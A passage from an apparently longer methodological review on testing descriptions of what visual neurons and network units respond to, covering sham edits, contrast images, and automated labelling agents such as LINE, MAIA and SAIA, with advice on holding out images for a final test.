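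Generating images of volcanoes tests whether a volcano is enough to activate a neuron, while removing a volcano from a photograph tests whether the neuron's response to that photograph depended on it. But removing the volcano also removes its slopes and smoke, so the neuron might be responding to either. Removing only the smoke would help to distinguish "volcano" from "smoke above a mountain".

The edits also failed in several ways. Sometimes the editor left the object in place, which could make a correct label look wrong. Sometimes it changed unrelated parts of the scene. Some edited images had a different resolution from the original, and when the researchers edited more images, they noticed that the change in resolution could lower activations by itself. This could make a wrong label look correct, because the activation would fall even if the object didn't matter. They concluded that someone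 still has to inspect the edits.

Even with flawless editing, almost any substantial change to the photographs is more likely to lower the neuron's activation than to raise it, because they activate it unusually strongly to begin with. The test therefore needs a *sham edit*, which changes something irrelevant by a similar amount. If removing a steam train lowers a neuron's activation from 10 to 2, and removing a nearby signal box lowers it from 10 to 8, the train accounts for a drop of about 6, not 8. When there are ten edits of each kind, comparing the strongest removal with the strongest sham also largely cancels the bias from taking a maximum.

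Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, measured the effect of sham edits when they added features to images. They described each image as a mixture of 1,000 *prototypes*, recurring visual patterns such as faces or buildings, and trained an image generator to redraw the image from that mixture. They could then strengthen particular prototypes without changing the others.

Strengthening face prototypes changed the predicted responses of face areas by 0.81 on a relative scale, while strengthening random prototypes in the same images changed them by 0.24. For body areas, the figures were 0.61 and 0.16. Random edits therefore had between a quarter and a third of the effect of targeted edits. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted edits, because Chen and colleagues chose the prototypes with the same model that predicted the responses. Removing features might also have different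 effects from adding them.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Replacing a feature removes one thing from the picture and adds another, and either change can affect the response. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) showed that image classifiers often use the absence of a feature as evidence. For example, a unit for "Irish setter" can be excited by a setter's snout and suppressed by the snouts of other breeds. If an edit replaces the setter's snout with a spaniel's and the activation falls, the cause may be the loss of the setter's snout, the presence of the spaniel's, or both.

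Covering the setter's snout without showing another, or adding a spaniel's snout elsewhere in the picture, would help separate these explanations. Using several different replacements also helps, because they are unlikely to all suppress the unit. The problem could easily arise in the macaque study too, since many V1 and V4 neurons fire below their resting rate for some images.

Context can cause the opposite error, in which a neuron keeps responding after the feature is removed. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques. In one of the areas they studied, the neurons responded to the place where a face should be, even when a mask, basket or paper bag covered the face. They also responded more strongly to the same non-face object when it was above a body than when it was elsewhere in the picture.

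An editor that replaces a person's face with a box could therefore leave much of a face neuron's response intact. A face without a body drove these neurons as strongly as a face with one, though the edited image alone might suggest that they respond to bodies. To see this pattern, a researcher has to show all four combinations: a face with a body, a face alone, an object above a body, and the object alone. "Faces" is a good description of what drives the neuron most strongly, but it doesn't cover all of the neuron's responses.

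The responses to hidden faces also began about 30–40 milliseconds later than those to visible ones. Single-neuron recordings can use this delay to separate the two kinds of response, but fMRI is much too slow to detect it.

### Causes that no alternative separates

No matter how many comparisons are made, a region may still be responding to some other feature that every positive image contains and every alternative lacks. For surfing, some alternatives separate more of the possible causes of the response than others.

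| Image | Water | Person | Balancing pose | Surfing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfer on a wave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty wave | Yes | No | No | No |
| Man fishing from a beach | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Skateboarder | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Water-skier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a region is described as responding to surfers. If it responds to the balancing pose instead, images of a wave and a man fishing would not reveal the error, but an image of a skateboarder would. A region that needs both the pose and water would not respond to the skateboarder, so the researcher would also need an image of a water-skier. A region that responds to surfers but not to water-skiers might still be responding to the shape of a surfboard or to a wall of water behind a standing figure.

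Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Some combinations, such as surfing without water, are also impossible to draw. Golbari and colleagues accept that their regions may be specific only compared with the alternatives they tried. A passed test is therefore easier to interpret when the report lists the alternatives tested and the response to each.

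Research on food shows how a plausible alternative explanation can go untested. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, identified two food-selective regions using the Natural Scenes Dataset, and BrainTRACE also found support for a food region. But people pick up many foods with their hands, as they do tools, so these responses may partly reflect graspability. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, pointed out that some earlier studies had defined food areas by a stronger response to food than to tools, which excludes any area that responds similarly to both.

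Researchers scanned people looking at graspable foods, tools, other objects and animals, with similar ranges of elongation and orientation in each group. Foods and tools activated similar parts of the visual cortex more than animals did. In one area on the left side of the brain, about 43% of the voxels that responded to either foods or tools responded to both. Other handheld objects didn't produce the same activation there, so being an object rather than an animal doesn't explain it.

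The response to food may therefore partly reflect how people handle it. This doesn't rule out a region that responds to food itself, since much of the activation didn't overlap and foods drew weaker responses than tools in some areas. Comparing a sandwich with a bowl of soup, and both with a hammer, would test the idea more directly. A language model's list of things that tend to appear with food might not include a hammer.

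### Choosing alternatives that could embarrass the description

The most useful alternative is an image that should produce a weak response if the description is right and a strong one if a plausible rival is right. A researcher can start by writing down several descriptions that fit all the positive images, then look for images that fit only one of them. A picture of a clock is almost useless for testing "surfing" because none of the rival descriptions predicts a strong response to it.

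Researchers can also use a predictive model to find alternatives that nobody has thought of. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) looked for such alternatives in areas known to respond to faces, places and bodies. They scanned four people looking at 185 images, fitted a model to each area, and used the models to screen about 3.45 million photographs. A single non-face among the images that drove the face area most strongly would have counted against the usual description.

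The top 5,000 images for each area all belonged to the expected category, as did a sample of 200 from the top 100,000. The collection included a large set of face photographs, which could have filled the top ranks and hidden other kinds of image, so the researchers removed that set and searched again. The top 5,000 images for the face area still all contained faces. Images that the researchers synthesised to drive each area even more strongly also showed the expected category.

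Ratan Murty and colleagues checked that the search could have found a counterexample by applying it to units in an artificial network that had responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes or objects. For those units, 85% of the top images were not faces, so the ordinary comparison between categories had made the units look much more face-selective than they were.

This is strong evidence about what drives the human face area most, as far as the model can predict it. The researchers would have scanned people looking at any counterexample, but the search found none. However, the model learned from natural photographs and probably can't predict responses to line drawings or symbols, so the search could have missed a counterexample of that kind.

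Finding faces in all the top images also doesn't show whether the model responds to the whole face or to parts of it. When the researchers hid different parts of the images, the model's response for the face area depended largely on the eyes and nose, and its response for the body area depended on hands and torsos.

Other alternatives come from earlier research. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) tested features that previous studies had linked to the face and place areas, using 5,152 images in 40 groups and brain scans of 32 people. The face area responded more to curved textures, such as bubbles, than to straight-edged ones, and more to rounded objects than to angular ones. In the place area, both differences were reversed. Responses to arrays of plain circles and arrays of plain diamonds did not differ significantly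 in either area.

These preferences are compatible with the face area responding most strongly to faces, but they suggest that some of the features that drive it also occur in other things. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* gives related evidence from networks trained to predict the responses of such areas. Even when the training images left out an area's preferred category, the networks mostly still preferred it.

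For a test of "faces", round, curved objects are therefore better alternatives than random photographs. Photographs of clocks and plates would be a reasonable start, and an editor could also scramble the features inside a face while keeping its outline.

When a researcher tries many alternatives, the one that counts most strongly against the description needs a second test on new images, just as the best of many descriptions does. If a water-skier drives the surfing region most strongly in the first test, the second should compare new pictures of surfers with new pictures of water-skiers, counting every picture.

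## Revising the description after each test

A failed test can show how to improve a description. Suppose someone describes a neuron as responding to "a glossy dark sphere", but an image that clearly shows one produces hardly any response. The description probably leaves out a condition, such as a bright highlight. If a glossy dark cube produces a strong response, the description is too narrow, and "a glossy dark object" might be better. Testing a description once, without revising it, can reveal both errors but doesn't correct them. Lad and colleagues, for example, kept each macaque description as Gemini first wrote it, whatever its score.

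### LINE's scoreboard

LINE, the method that Zaigrajew and colleagues developed for artificial neurons, revises descriptions with a small language model, an image generator and a list of scores. It works as follows:

1. Run 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network. Take the five class names whose photographs activate the neuron most and five others at random. Generate images for all ten names and enter their scores on a scoreboard.
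2. Show the scoreboard to the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, along with a list of its own earlier proposals, which it must not repeat. Ask for one new concept of one to three words.
3. Generate five images of the concept with SDXL.
4. Average the neuron's activation over the five images and add the result to the scoreboard.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Ask the language model what the three best concepts have in common, and score its answer in the same way.
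7. Return the concept with the highest score, whichever step it came from.

The prompt includes worked examples of the reasoning the language model should use. In one, a soccer ball, a ladybug and dice all score highly, and the right proposal is "polka dots". The score is a plain average because an average needs no control images and, unlike AUC, still distinguishes between concepts that all score highly.

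### Ten rounds for one neuron

The table shows the whole search for neuron 1255, during which the description changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The best concepts on the starting scoreboard were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62).

| Round | Proposal | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel bars (already on the scoreboard) | 0.35 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
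| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | Dumbbell (already on the scoreboard) | 0.72 |
| 9 | Barbell (already on the scoreboard) | 0.62 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

Only one of the eleven proposals scored higher than "pool table". Three were wasted on starting names that already had scores, because the list of forbidden concepts includes only the language model's own proposals.

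The reasoning behind the successful proposal was poor. The language model wrote that it couldn't use "flat surface" again and that a pool table, a dumbbell and a barbell all involve the use of weights, which isn't true of pool tables. The proposal succeeded because the images of weightlifting activated the neuron. The method can therefore work even when the language model reasons badly, provided that it guesses often enough and the scores are reliable.

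### What the extra rounds add

Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the language model supplied the best label for 25% of neurons on average, and for up to 44%. For the other 75%, the best label was one of the ImageNet class names on the starting scoreboard.

The full method raised the average AUC by 0.05 over the best starting name. If the language model changed only a quarter of the labels, the neurons with new labels gained about 0.2 on average, which is a large improvement. These are presumably the neurons that no ImageNet class describes well.

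The researchers also ran the search for 20 rounds on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The best score rose quickly for about five rounds, then steadily until round 15, and hardly at all after that. The default of ten rounds therefore stops a little early, but image generation takes 88% of the computing time, so extra rounds would make the search much slower.

Some of the later rise could be luck. The curve tracks the best score so far, so it can't fall, and it would rise slowly even if every new proposal were no better than the last. Scoring the leading concept on new images after each round would show how much of the rise was real.

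The search also depends on the names it starts with. One feature seemed to respond to graduation attire, but none of the starting names were related to that, and LINE never found it. Starting from captions of the images that most activated the feature would probably have helped.

### MAIA chooses its own experiments

LINE runs the same experiment in every round, but an *agent*, a language model that can use software tools and decide what to do next, can choose a different one each time. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the first such agent for vision networks. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that takes in both text and images, to write short programs that run experiments on a neuron.

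MAIA can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate the neuron most, generate images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, edit images, and measure the neuron's response to any of them. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate a bow tie on a pet and another on a child, then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt. To guard against finding only what the current hypothesis predicts, it can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

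To test MAIA's labels, the researchers had GPT-4 write image prompts based on labels from MAIA, from the one-pass method MILAN and from human experts. Some prompts described images that should activate the neuron, and others described unrelated images. The researchers pooled all the prompts, and another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, a prompt about dogs based on another method's label can end up among the seven that should leave the neuron inactive. The omission shows when the resulting image activates the neuron.

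The table shows the average activation for the prompts that best fitted each label. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

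MAIA clearly beat MILAN. But CLIP-Dissect, which like MILAN labels each neuron in one pass, came very close to MAIA on two of the three networks, at a fraction of the cost. It did badly only on the third, DINO.

MAIA's best-documented failure is stopping its tests too soon. In one case, it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any of the photographs had. It then gave the neuron a label specific to that image without testing anything more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say MAIA still needs human supervision.

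The prompt may have contributed. It instructed MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the new activations were higher than in earlier experiments, to prefer a specific description like "dogs running on the grass" to "dog", and to give complete descriptions. A single image with the highest activation so far satisfies the first two instructions but provides little evidence that the description is complete.

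MAIA's tools caused other errors. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or failed to remove the intended one, and the generator sometimes applied a colour or other attribute to the wrong part of the picture. Replacing GPT-4V with Gemini 1.0 Pro or the open model LLaVA-Next caused new problems. For example, Gemini once reported an activation for a cat picture that had never been generated.

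Open models have since improved enough to do this work. In 2025, Josep Lopez Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA built on open-source models. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a similar agent on models small enough for a researcher's own computer. The agent's instructions are to prefer small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits each, and to give a confidence score with its label. After 25 rounds, it is told to conclude.

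### SAIA learns from failed predictions

SAIA, a successor to MAIA, must test its conclusion before stopping. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built it to find out what besides the object itself affects an image classifier's score for that object (*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, 2025). For example, a classifier might score teddy bears higher when they appear in a classroom.

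SAIA first uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run experiments much like MAIA's and reaches a conclusion such as "educational settings". A separate language model then writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. In this example, all 20 prompts include a teddy bear, but only the first ten put it in an educational setting. FLUX.1 generates the images and the classifier scores them.

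If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent receives all the images with their scores, along with the ten highest-scoring photographs. It is instructed to gather the high-scoring images from every group and look for what they share. The prompt attributes the failed hypothesis to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more likely to abandon it. In the teddy bear case, the highest-scoring images showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA replaced "educational settings" with a hypothesis about children interacting with the bear.

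The cycle can run up to ten times, which costs about $3, but SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one whose predictions best matched the scores.

### Testing SAIA on planted dependencies

To check SAIA's answers, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers with 18 kinds of known dependencies. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a chosen feature. For example, a bird classifier might give its full score when the bird is on a beach and a reduced score elsewhere. The reduction was severe in one version of the benchmark and milder in another.

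For each conclusion, the researchers generated ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and counted how many scored as expected. This measure rose over successive rounds in both versions and came close to the result for the true description.

SAIA also did better than the best of ten independent agents that worked like MAIA and didn't revise their conclusions. Since ten attempts give ten chances to get lucky, this suggests that revision helps by using what went wrong, not just by allowing more tries.

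The advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. On the classifiers with severe reductions, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description to the alternatives 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were right. If the two were equally good in 80% of cases and SAIA's was better in the rest, GPT-4 would choose SAIA's 60% of the time.

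Ten more classifiers depended on two features. Five gave a full score only when both features were present, for example to a wooden bench on a beach. The other five gave a full score when either was present, for example to a wooden bench anywhere or any bench on a beach. The table shows how many of the features each agent found.

| Features needed | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
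|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Either | MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

It makes sense that revision helps when the classifier needs both features. If SAIA concludes "wooden benches", most of its images of wooden benches won't show a beach, so they will score low and prompt another round. When either feature is enough, all the wooden benches score high, so the error shows up only if one of the images that should score low happens to show a metal bench on a beach.

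Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one of two sufficient features. That could explain one of its four failures, but in the other three it found neither feature. For the bench classifier, it settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden.

The researchers also sabotaged the image generator by replacing half of SAIA's prompts with blank ones, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. In another test, the classifier gave higher scores to ties worn by men, and the researchers controlled how often a prompt for "a person" produced a man. SAIA found the dependency every time but needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men, as the unmodified generator was. If every picture of a tie also shows a man, the scores can't show whether the man affects them.

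Finally, Li and colleagues used SAIA on two real models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, and checked SAIA's conclusions on photographs. Each pair of numbers gives the average score with and without the feature.

| Object and model | Feature SAIA identified | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist, CLIP | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
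| Biker, YOLOv8 | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv8 | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences are all in the same direction on photographs as on generated images, which is good evidence that the generator didn't create them. But both CLIP differences shrank, and for a third CLIP concept, wine glasses, the difference fell from 0.06 to 0.01, which is too small to interpret without knowing how widely the scores varied. The larger differences for YOLOv8 could also have other causes, because photographs with and without a crosswalk differ in many ways.

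### Results from language models and brain models

Studies of language models disagree about whether revision improves explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, judged 38% of the explanations from Delphi, a one-pass method, to be failures. They built an agent to form hypotheses, run experiments and refine the explanations, but it scored no better than Delphi. They wondered whether the agent was too weak or the scoring method couldn't measure an improvement. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that an agent improved on one-pass explanations for Google's Gemma 2 models. That agent proposes competing hypotheses and tests them against each other with targeted controls, which may be why it did better.

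*Braintree* (Deb, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that experiments on predictive models of human visual cortex. Given a hypothesis, it consults the literature, designs an experiment, builds a set of images, runs them through the models and uses the results to design a stronger test. A person can step in at any stage.

Braintree first reproduced published findings with the original images, then built entirely new sets of images to check whether the effects held. A finding that held only for the original images would probably depend on something peculiar to them. However, testing with new images can't reveal an error in the predictive model, because the same model produces the responses to the original and new images. An agent that runs hundreds of experiments on one model has many opportunities to find such an error and mistake it for a property of the brain.

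### How revision distorts descriptions

A search that keeps the highest-scoring description tends to make descriptions narrower. Suppose a neuron responds with 1.0 to owls and 0.9 to all other birds. "Bird" is the better description, but "owl" gets the higher average, so LINE would return "owl". The score would rise while coverage fell sharply, as in the earlier owl example.

Repeated revision can also exaggerate the description. If a neuron's response increases with contrast, "a glossy dark sphere with a highlight" will score lower than "a jet-black glass ball with a blazing white highlight". After enough rounds, the phrase describes something close to an MEI, which may not resemble much of what the neuron ordinarily responds to. Zaigrajew and colleagues offer LINE as an alternative to methods that synthesise such images. That is a reasonable use for it, but the resulting phrase doesn't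 describe everything that drives the neuron.

Changing the search objective would reduce both problems. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that average activation is only weakly related to how well a label predicts responses across a dataset, and suggest that later versions might aim for accurate prediction. Looking for failures in both directions, as SAIA does, also helps, because a strong response to an image that should score low is evidence that the description is too narrow.

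The search can also overfit to the tools it uses. The generator swap revealed a small effect of this kind in LINE's scores. A search that uses a digital twin will favour descriptions whose responses the twin overestimates.

Even with a perfect generator, luck would inflate the winning score because it is the highest of many. LINE compares up to 21 concepts per neuron, with five images each. If all 21 were equally good and the responses to individual images had a standard deviation of 1, the highest average would be about 0.8 above the true value.

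Stopping at the first success has a similar effect, because every extra round gives another wrong description a chance to pass SAIA's test by luck. The images that guided the search therefore can't also confirm its result.

### Keeping images for the final test

The remedy is to divide the images into two sets. The first set can guide any decision in the search, including which prompts to choose, which concepts to drop and when to stop. The researcher then finalizes the exact wording of the description and tests it once on the second set, which played no part in the search.

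The second set has to contain new images. LINE always uses the same random starting points for the same concept, which is why "dumbbell" scored exactly 0.72 both times. Running it again would reproduce any images that scored high by chance. New starting points prevent this, but the images would still share the generator's biases, so a different generator is better.

Rott Shaham and colleagues followed this principle with MAIA, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5 in its experiments. They tested its labels on images from DALL-E 3. Li and colleagues also list DALL-E 3 as the generator for evaluating SAIA, which used FLUX.1 in its search.

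One MAIA experiment shows why it matters to use different image generators for the search and the final test. When MAIA used DALL-E 3 for both, the average activation in the final test rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on the CLIP network, though it fell slightly on DINO. The researchers concluded that better tools produce better labels. DALL-E 3 does follow prompts more faithfully, but some of the gain may have come from using the same generator for the search and the test. A final test with a third generator would distinguish between these explanations.

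For a single artificial neuron, a sound procedure could look like this:

- Search with SDXL, which takes about 105 images at LINE's default settings.
- Fix the description, and have a language model that hasn't seen the search write 50 varied prompts from it.
- Generate the images with another generator, and discard any that don't show what the description says before looking at the responses.
- Do the same with another neuron's description to provide the controls.
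- Compare the two sets using all the remaining images, and report how many descriptions the search tried.
- Check coverage on strongly activating photographs that the search never used.

For a neuron in an animal, researchers can run the search on a digital twin, where testing each image takes very little effort. They can then screen the finished description on new images with a second twin and use the entire recording session for the final test. The animal would see perhaps 15 images per neuron instead of the hundred or more that the search needed.

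Changes to the method also count as revision. A researcher who adjusts a prompt until the descriptions of 20 neurons score well has fitted the prompt to those neurons, so the descriptions' scores will be too high. Lad and colleagues avoided this by developing their prompt on neurons set aside for that purpose.

A description that fails the final test can be revised again, and the images it failed on may be the best guide to what is wrong. But once those images have guided a revision, they can no longer serve as a final test, so the new description needs to be tested on a new set.
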